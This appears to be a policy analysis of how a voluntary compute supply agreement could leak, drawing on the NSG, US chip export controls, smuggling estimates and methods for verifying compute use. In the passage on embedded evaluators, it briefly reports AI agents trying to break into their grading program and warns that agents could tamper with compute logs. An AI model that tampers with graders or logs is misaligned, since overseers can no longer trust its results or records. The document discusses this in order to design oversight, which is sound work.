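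The NSG decides by consensus, so a single government can block a change. In 2008, the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from its usual condition that a buyer accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. India had never met that condition, but it was a large market and an increasingly important American partner. Since 2016, China has blocked India's attempts to join. Consensus protects members from commitments they dislike, which helps to keep them in the group, but it also leads them to bargain over exceptions. Compute providers could expect similar pressure to exempt an excluded developer that was a valuable customer or favoured by a government.

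Members have also stretched the rules without leaving. China joined in 2004 and later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full inspections. China argued that an agreement made before it joined already covered them. Other members objected, but China went ahead with the reactors and stayed in the group. A cloud provider that signed a supply agreement could make a similar argument for its existing contracts, some of which run to 2036.

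Supply from outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) did even more damage. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea until 2003. The network used a factory in Malaysia and trading companies in Dubai. Like Pakistan, both places were outside the NSG, but some of the network's suppliers worked in European member states. North Korea, also a non-member, helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007. Buyers got around the NSG through non-member states and through private intermediaries inside member states, and an AI developer refused compute by signatories would try the same two routes.

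It is hard to say how much the NSG has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Few countries have acquired them since 1975, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspections and American security guarantees all contributed to that. Any delay was valuable because a weapons programme takes many years and governments could use the time for diplomacy. A six-month compute limit gives signatories far less time to notice a new supplier and respond.

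The greatest difference between the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and an agreement among cloud companies is that the NSG's members are states. They can search ships, use intelligence services and imprison exporters, and they have reasons to prevent proliferation that don't depend on any company's profits. Cloud companies can only refuse business and cancel contracts. Enrichment equipment has few legitimate buyers, while banks and hospitals also use the GPUs that train frontier models. A developer can also use GPUs on another continent without moving any hardware across a border.

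## What chip export controls show about leakage

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These export controls are the closest real parallel to a compute supply agreement, because suppliers have to turn away particular buyers who can pay. Although the controls carry legal penalties, which a voluntary agreement would lack, Chinese companies have still obtained a good deal of restricted compute.

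The penalties can be large. According to *News and Updates* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, Applied Materials, which makes chip-making machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for sending equipment worth about $126 million to a blacklisted company in China through South Korea. The fine was twice the value of the sale, the most the law allows. If a seller's profit margin is m and the chance of detection is q, the expected fine at that rate exceeds the profit when q is greater than m/2. At a 20% margin, the chance of detection must exceed 10%. The engineering company Bosch, which reported its own sales to Huawei, agreed to a penalty of half their value. If every fine were that low, the chance of detection would have to exceed 40% at the same margin.

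A voluntary agreement might give buyers less reason to evade it than export controls do. The controls depend on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer cannot regain access by changing its behavior. A developer that signatories refuse to supply could regain access by accepting the limit, or might only have to wait a few months. But evasion would also be easier, because renting from a non-signatory is legal, while smugglers risk prison. The amount of smuggling is therefore a poor guide to how much a voluntary agreement would leak. A better guide is how much Chinese companies rented chips abroad, since they could do so openly for several years.

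### From buying chips to renting them

BIS tightened the 2022 controls after a year, partly because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the limits. The revised controls also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. They did not expressly cover a Chinese company that used someone else's chips over a network.

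Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that by January 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was one of the largest cloud customers of Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

Stricter sales rules seem to have led Chinese companies to rent more computing power abroad. Nvidia sold the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the rules, to Chinese customers until April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict it too. From then on, Alibaba and ByteDance shifted more training of their newest language models to Singapore and Malaysia, TechSpot reports, citing the Financial Times.

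The deals became very large. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes a plan for Aolani, a cloud company, to install the chips for ByteDance. They would provide about 82,000 H100 equivalents, roughly as much as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Aolani said it was then operating only about $100 million worth of hardware. A non-signatory provider's present size may therefore be a poor guide to how much it could supply to an excluded buyer that was ready to pay.

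The Biden administration tried to control where chips went with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies would have had almost unrestricted access, most other countries would have needed licences and faced limits on quantity, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, would have remained cut off. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the Trump administration announced days before the May 15, 2025 compliance deadline that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told ChinaTalk when the rule came out that it did not solve the problem of remote access.

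The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says BIS could have restricted rentals earlier by attaching conditions to export licences, but suggests that the government may have had reasons not to. Rentals let American officials see what Chinese companies are doing, keep those companies dependent on American technology, and let Washington cut off access later. The last reason has some force, because ending a rental is easier than recovering a chip that has reached China. However, cutting off access only works if the government does it before the companies finish the computing they rented the chips for.

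### How many chips got through

The most thorough published estimate of smuggling comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It draws on indictments and investigative reports of missing or diverted chips, which together pointed to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, it estimates the real total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, with 90% confidence. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's estimate of 450,000 is lower but within that range.

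Other methods also suggest considerable smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stocks that sellers claimed implied around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though sellers may exaggerate or list the same chips twice. CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

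The other method compares customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per chip in the ByteDance deal, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 105,000 H100e. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

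Estimates of rented compute are much less certain. King estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate for data centres abroad, just over a million, is near the bottom of that range. King knows of no cloud provider that tells the public or the US government how much compute it rents to Chinese companies.

The leakage rate depends on how much more compute Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. If they would have bought another 5 million H100e, a quarter of what chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, then the 660,000 smuggled and 1 million rented would put the leakage rate at about 33%. If they would have bought another 10 million, the rate would be about 17%. These rates leave out the Chinese-made chips that replaced some imports. They also include rentals that would have happened without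 the controls, since ByteDance earns a quarter of its revenue outside China and has reason to keep servers abroad.

The US government has also permitted chip exports to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them were H200s, they would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. However, these approvals may not all have led to deliveries. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) reported in March that, according to US officials, no H200s had yet been sold under the policy, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times has since described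 a halt in shipments.

The H200 policy was also open to influence from the companies it restricted. The Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed security conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and explained their position to US agencies. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of their edits. Suppliers in a voluntary agreement would have the same reason to speak for their best customers, and there might be no government negotiating with them.

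### The Remote Access rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. A seller now needs a licence to export advanced chips or servers if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States.

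TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as the National Law Review (2026) calculates. It also takes only 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a year of that delivers:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ **9.5 × 10^24 FLOP**

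A restricted company that stayed at the threshold would need slightly more than a year to reach the European Union's 10^25 FLOP mark, and about 137 years to match a frontier training run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence.

BIS adds up the compute that all restricted companies get from one data centre or from several linked ones. Data centres count as linked if they share workloads as a single system, even when they are far apart. In principle, a Chinese developer could still rent slightly less than the threshold from each of a hundred unlinked data centres, for a total of about 75,000 H100s. Connecting them for one training run would probably make them linked, but using each separately to serve customers or run small experiments might not.

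#### Who has to know what

The rule makes chip sellers responsible for their customers' customers. A seller must obtain the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to show them to BIS. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control, to stop a Chinese company from renting through a subsidiary or spun-off business. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew about a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

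Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer in an unrestricted country that acts as an intermediary, either by training models for a restricted company or by providing models to one. A data centre also needs permission if it starts serving restricted companies on this scale after the chips are delivered, even if its present owner had no part in the original export.

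A voluntary supply agreement could copy most of this, but it would have trouble copying the presumption of knowledge. BIS can penalise a chip seller for supplying a data centre that withholds information. Signatories could only threaten to refuse the data centre, which might then buy from someone else.

#### Five countries and the exemption for American companies

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties, the products, their TPP and the quantity.

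The exemption applies only to these country licences. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without such a licence, but the worldwide threshold still applies if it rents the chips to restricted companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the threshold has no exception for data centres run by American companies.

#### What can still get through

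Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence or stop. According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), the rule was due to be published on November 19, which would put the deadline at February 17, 2027. In 90 days, a cluster of 36,000 B200s at 40% utilisation could deliver about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. A 90-day transition may be reasonable for a permanent rule, but it would take up half of a six-month voluntary limit.

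Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap. Chips there have not left the country, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents them. The Carnegie Endowment finds that BIS has few other tools to stop such rentals. ByteDance could in principle replace some of its Malaysian compute with compute in Virginia, if an American provider had spare capacity and was willing to rent it out.

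There is also an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance is an obvious candidate, since recommendations are central to TikTok. The same GPUs can train a language model the next day, so the exclusion depends on somebody noticing what they are used for. (Katten adds that the rule's introduction seems to contradict it, by allowing recommender services only 90 days without a licence.)

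### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known suspected intermediary, and what happened to all of its chips is still disputed. It grew in about three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's largest buyers of American chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole*, which cites CNN. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years.

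US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies doing so and says it takes export law extremely seriously. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation and Singapore is conducting its own, but as of early December neither had announced a finding that Megaspeed broke the law.

On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six companies it considers connected to Megaspeed to the Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to buy American goods and usually will not get one. A listing is a judgement about risk, not a conviction. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* cites a Financial Times report that Apex lent money to Megaspeed through its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged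 its entire business as collateral. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. Even if Apex diverted no chips, a provider that checked only Megaspeed's shareholders would have missed a lender with that much power over the company.

The listing came more than two years after the investigation began, counting from early 2024. The Commerce Department had added nobody to the list since October 2025. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS made additions every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. It warned that a list loses value when it stops growing, because smuggling networks keep changing their intermediaries. Signatories to a supply agreement would need to update their own list of excluded buyers and affiliates at least as often as BIS did in those years.

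Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the accusation. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for him. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that on December 1 he told members of Congress under oath that Nvidia complies with export law and that he did not believe the relationship had compromised national security.

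Accounts of Huang's testimony differ on whether he acknowledged that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang accepted that some American AI chips had been diverted there but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, states that he conceded some were Nvidia's. The hearing was closed, and lawmakers have promised a transcript.

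It is also unclear when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments said investigators asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that he ordered a block in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

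According to the committee's summary, Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told its server makers, who distribute its chips in Southeast Asia, that it had blocked sales to Alice Huang's network. He said that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, as a sign of smuggling. *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026) quotes Meeks as saying after the interview that Nvidia had "no real person in charge" of export compliance. These are politicians' accounts, and Nvidia says that Teter described its compliance programme and new safeguards. But a refusal to sell, including a voluntary one, does little if the distributors never hear of it.

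### Where the chips are going now

By November 12, before BIS released the rule, Chinese AI companies were trying to secure computing capacity abroad because they expected new restrictions, according to a Reuters report cited in HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid spy scandal*. If providers negotiated a supply agreement in public for months, the buyers it would exclude could likewise sign long contracts before it took effect.

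Asian neoclouds are now losing Chinese customers and looking for American ones. This is a success for export controls, but it would be a problem for a voluntary limit in the United States. An excluded American developer could rent the data centres that Chinese customers had to leave, and the rule gives the owners no reason to refuse.

In the five countries that now need licences, the exemption favours Amazon, Microsoft and other American companies over local neoclouds. That would help a supply agreement among hyperscalers, since more of the region's compute would belong to signatories. But local neoclouds could look to build in countries without the licence requirement, so new chips may go there instead. The Tech Portal notes that an early report of the rule also listed Norway and South Africa, which were absent from Bloomberg's account of the final version. The United Arab Emirates' government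 and approved companies have been able to receive AI chips without a licence since July 2026. The 12 million TPP threshold still applies in all these countries, and BIS can add countries to the list.

Malaysia has tightened its own rules. Since July 2025, it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that enter or leave the country, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. In November 2026, its trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The US government has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

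It is too early to measure how much Chinese companies have lost. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) cites a CNBC report that reduced access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could together widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. Chinese analysts in the article expect developers to use more domestic chips, particularly for running finished models.

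### Whether BIS may regulate remote access

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit authority over remote access. WilmerHale points out that this makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already had the authority.

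BIS answers that it is still regulating chips. It has long been able to require a licence for goods when the exporter knows they are meant for a forbidden use, and the new rule defines large-scale rental to restricted companies as such a use. This argument seems strongest for chips that a seller has not yet shipped. It is weaker for chips already in a foreign data centre, where BIS treats a change of use as a new transfer even though the hardware has not moved. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences are meant to be exceptions to.

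BIS also maintains that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. Under its reading of that year's rules, exporting chips "for" a Chinese company includes exporting them to a foreign data centre where that company uses more than 50% of the compute. BIS has encouraged companies that broke this rule to report themselves, but many could reasonably reply that they had relied on its earlier advice.

Cloud providers in a voluntary agreement could turn a customer away without authority from Congress, although competition law might restrict what they agree to do together. They could also write limits on use and resale into their contracts, as Katten now advises data centres to do for export compliance. A government agency has to show that a statute covers each of these steps.

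The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. Supporters of tighter controls want Congress to act before Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. If Congress does not pass the bill by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

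## How leakage is detected

Detecting leakage requires checking that signatories are keeping their word and finding out what non-signatories are supplying. The first task is manageable because signatories can open their records to an auditor. The second is harder because non-signatories have not agreed to anything, so they have no commitment to answer questions about what they supply.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the audit of a developer in a similar way. The auditor must confirm that the visible compute is used as the developer claims and rule out hidden compute. Lifland argues that hidden compute can defeat almost any limit, even one that never mentions compute. For example, a developer that promises to wait before using a new model for research could break the promise on unmonitored chips. Those chips could easily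 belong to a non-signatory, so even an auditor who checks only signatories needs some information about everyone else.

### What signatory providers can see

A provider runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check before supplying any compute. The provider asks who the customer is, who owns it and what it plans to run, and compares the answers with company registers and a list of excluded buyers. The check catches an excluded developer that applies under its own name or through a subsidiary with public ownership records, but misses a permitted customer that later sublets its chips. It can also miss a lender with power over the customer, as Alibaba's subsidiary Apex may have had over Megaspeed. A provider that wants the business might not ask hard questions, and a voluntary agreement would lack the Remote Access rule's presumption of knowledge when the answers are incomplete.

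The provider's records become more informative once the customer is using the chips. Without reading any of the customer's data, the provider can see how many chips the customer has, for how long, and how much electricity and network traffic they use. Using 50,000 chips for 90 days adds up to 108 million GPU-hours, which is hard to overlook on a bill.

A customer could split a large job into pieces that look unremarkable. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, studies this problem under realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe, and concludes that such splitting can likely be detected. But a customer can also spread the work across several providers. If five signatories each see a fifth of it, they would have to compare records to notice the total, and none of them has a record of work done at a non-signatory.

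Billing records also don't show whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers, and an agreement may allow only one of these. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the two can be told apart by the electric current a GPU draws. Kimpson measured the current with a Rogowski coil, which fits around a power cable, and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson then trained a statistical model on the permitted work, which in this experiment was idling and inference, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When used for continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours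 of permitted work.

At that rate, 50,000 GPUs with a coil each would raise about 5,700 false alarms an hour. This may be less of a problem than it seems. The rate is estimated from a single alarm, and a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, while false alarms might be scattered. The recording of permitted work is a greater weakness, because an operator who secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording can cause the monitor to treat training as normal and miss it from then on. The experiment also counted all training as forbidden, whereas most proposals for pacing would let safety researchers train models. The coil works without the operator's help, but someone has to enter the data centre to fit it, and a non-signatory can refuse entry.

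Embedded evaluators would work at the developer, not the cloud provider. With an employee's access to code, job schedules and colleagues, they could find out what a job is for, which is hard to tell from a bill or power use. They would learn about outside compute only if it left a trace at the developer, such as an invoice or results that the developer's own chips could not have produced. They would also need records that the developer's AI agents could not alter. In the summer of 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program grading them. Similar agents could tamper with a compute log.

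### The Dean and Larsen audit

The most detailed proposal for checking a developer's use of compute, published by Dean and Larsen in November 2026, has four steps.

1. **Log.** The company records every workload with the GPU-hours it used, the type of GPU, the time and the user. Research jobs also need their code and datasets, and a pointer to whatever person, program or agent started them. For customers' work, the log includes the model and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).
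2. **Classify.** AI systems and human reviewers decide whether each job advances capabilities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and estimates how much compute was idle.
3. **Publish.** The company discloses the shares, its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it classified as harmless, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to come up.
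4. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

In one example of a company that is not pacing, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute. Another 2% serves customers whose conversations later help to train models, which brings the total contributing to capabilities to 66%. Safeguards against misuse and research that doesn't advance capabilities take 4% each, and 7% is idle. An auditor would have good reason to look closely at the idle chips. Seven percent of the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 is about 83,000, more than the entire cluster of H200s that SpaceX was offering to new tenants. Measurements of electrical current like Kimpson's could help, because a GPU that is training a model doesn't look idle.

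Dean and Larsen estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies were under considerable pressure to cheat. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, it would have been about 71,000 H100e for Anthropic. Whether an error of this size is acceptable depends on the limit. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. With a 6-point error, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. Under the stricter 5% cap that the AI Futures Project has suggested, a company that reported 5% could be using 11%, more than twice as much. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail, so others still need to test the 6% figure.

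Defining what counts as compute use is also difficult. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses how to make counting a model's compute practical and hard to manipulate without discouraging responsible risk management. For example, a developer would have a reason to run fewer safety tests if they counted towards a cap, and to call more of its work safety testing if they didn't.

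#### Compute outside the records

The log covers workloads on the company's own systems, including chips it rents and manages itself. If a subsidiary, contractor or business partner rents chips and passes on the results, the work may never appear in the log, so an auditor could confirm every entry and still reach the wrong total. Lifland adds that a company could use another developer's publicly available models for its own AI research, and the compute would then appear in the other developer's records as ordinary customer use.

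Outside compute and misclassified research are among the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most, partly because a company can drift into either without anyone deciding to lie. A research team short of approved compute may find a partner that has some. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is not using outside compute in this way. They would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and later in financial reports, where a false statement has more serious legal consequences. They expect this to prompt chief executives and boards to investigate their own companies. It would not help if employees hid the work from their managers, or if executives were willing to lie.

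### What is visible from outside

To find outside compute, an auditor has to look for its suppliers. The following methods can provide some information about non-signatory suppliers.

| Method | Who holds the data | What it shows | What it misses | Must the non-signatory cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Chip makers, server makers and distributors | The first buyer, the model and the number of chips | Resale and rental | No, if the sellers share their records |
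| Chip registry | Whoever runs the registry | The current owner and address of each chip | Owners that don't report, and the chips' users | Yes, unless a law or sales contract requires it |
| Location checks | The owner and usually the chip maker | Where each chip is | Who uses it, and for what | Yes |
| Power and satellite data | Utilities and satellite companies | The site and rough size of a data centre | Its customers and their workloads | No |
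| Financial disclosures | Listed companies | Revenue, spending and some large contracts | Most private companies, and exact chip counts | No, but the company must have to publish accounts |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | The real customer and the purpose of the work | Whatever nobody reports | No |

#### Sales records and registries

Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few server makers know where they first sent nearly every advanced chip. If they signed a supply agreement, an auditor could use their records to learn how many chips a neocloud had bought, without asking the neocloud. The records are less useful once the buyer moves the chips. When Bloomberg found Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, the server maker Gigabyte confirmed it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia but did not name the customer. Malaysia's trade minister has since urged Nvidia to disclose which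 companies buy its GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

A registry would track chips after sales records stop. It would list each chip by serial number, and owners would report every sale, move and disposal. This could help detect resale if the new owners reported it. It would not detect rental, because a chip keeps the same owner and address when its user changes. A supply agreement would therefore also need a record of large renters, which non-signatories have no obligation to provide.

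#### Location checks

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can locate some of its chips. The owner installs a small open-source program on its servers, which collects operating data and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. On Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, it can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

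The system judges location partly by how long messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. That rules out Shanghai, which is almost 4,000 km away. A slow answer proves much less, because congestion can delay a message from a nearby chip.

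On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence system, so that they can show export officials where their chips are. It also said it would continue its checks at customers' sites after delivery. The system covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, which is well below 1% of the AI chips that JPMorgan expected suppliers to ship in 2026 alone. Nvidia has not given a timetable for the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has also not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures.

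The location-check requirement also covers the wrong companies for a voluntary limit in the United States. An American neocloud outside the agreement would not have to install the software. Even if it did, an excluded developer could rent its chips, and the check would not detect the rental because the chips would not have moved.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some kind of tracking for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. As of early December 2026, it is close to becoming law but has not passed. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher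 curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a way to detect diversion to countries such as China, but it leaves the method fairly open. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which lists periodic on-site audits as one option and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. ZDNet Korea reports that this version does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, accepts some existing security practices, and lets the department waive parts of the rules. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections give a smuggler time to move chips out or back in before the inspectors arrive. Random visits would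 avoid this, and the bill does not prevent the department from choosing them.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account, which MIT Technology Review reported. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, but its announcement two weeks later supports his account, at least for the newer chips.

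If the bill becomes law in December, the requirement might not apply until December 2027, too late for a six-month limit that starts in January. It also covers only chips abroad, so it could help find smuggled chips and count the hardware in foreign data centres, but it would not help detect a neocloud in Texas that rents to an excluded developer.

#### Power and satellite data

An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, as much as nearly 60,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, often long before the chips arrive. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* calls monitoring compute "moderately transparent" for this reason, but adds that an agreement would have to compel owners to produce logs of how they had used it. The agreement would not oblige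 a non-signatory provider to produce those logs.

Satellite observation provides good evidence of new capacity but poor evidence of leakage. If a non-signatory provider replaces a bank with an excluded developer as a customer, the building looks the same and may use about as much power as before. The New Indian Express similarly notes that a data centre training its next model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The newspaper compares this to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. A compute agreement that relied on satellites could similarly limit the construction of large data centres, but not what happens inside them.

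*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a non-expert, finds that the technical tools for checking workloads are not ready to use. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Governments could order that, but signatories to a voluntary agreement could shut down only their own data centres.

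#### Financial disclosures

Listed companies must tell investors much about their business, whether or not they have signed the limits. A filing like the one Anthropic made before its stock-market listing could identify the non-signatories that served an excluded developer.

Most disclosures are much less detailed. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips partly from Nvidia's statements about its customers. For example, Nvidia said that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2025. Analysts have to guess which companies Nvidia means and convert dollars into chips. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia gave no figure for this group.

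Owning chips is also different from using them, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) stresses, because some developers rent most of the chips they use. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind is larger than Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025. Outside estimates this uncertain can show who has a lot of compute but could easily miss a leaked cluster of 50,000 chips. Quarterly reports also arrive late, so a 90-day training run could finish before its host published its next accounts.

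#### Whistleblowers

An employee of a non-signatory may know things that satellite images can't show, such as the real customer's name. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and forbid employers to punish them. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* adds that officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. On a fine the size of the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million.

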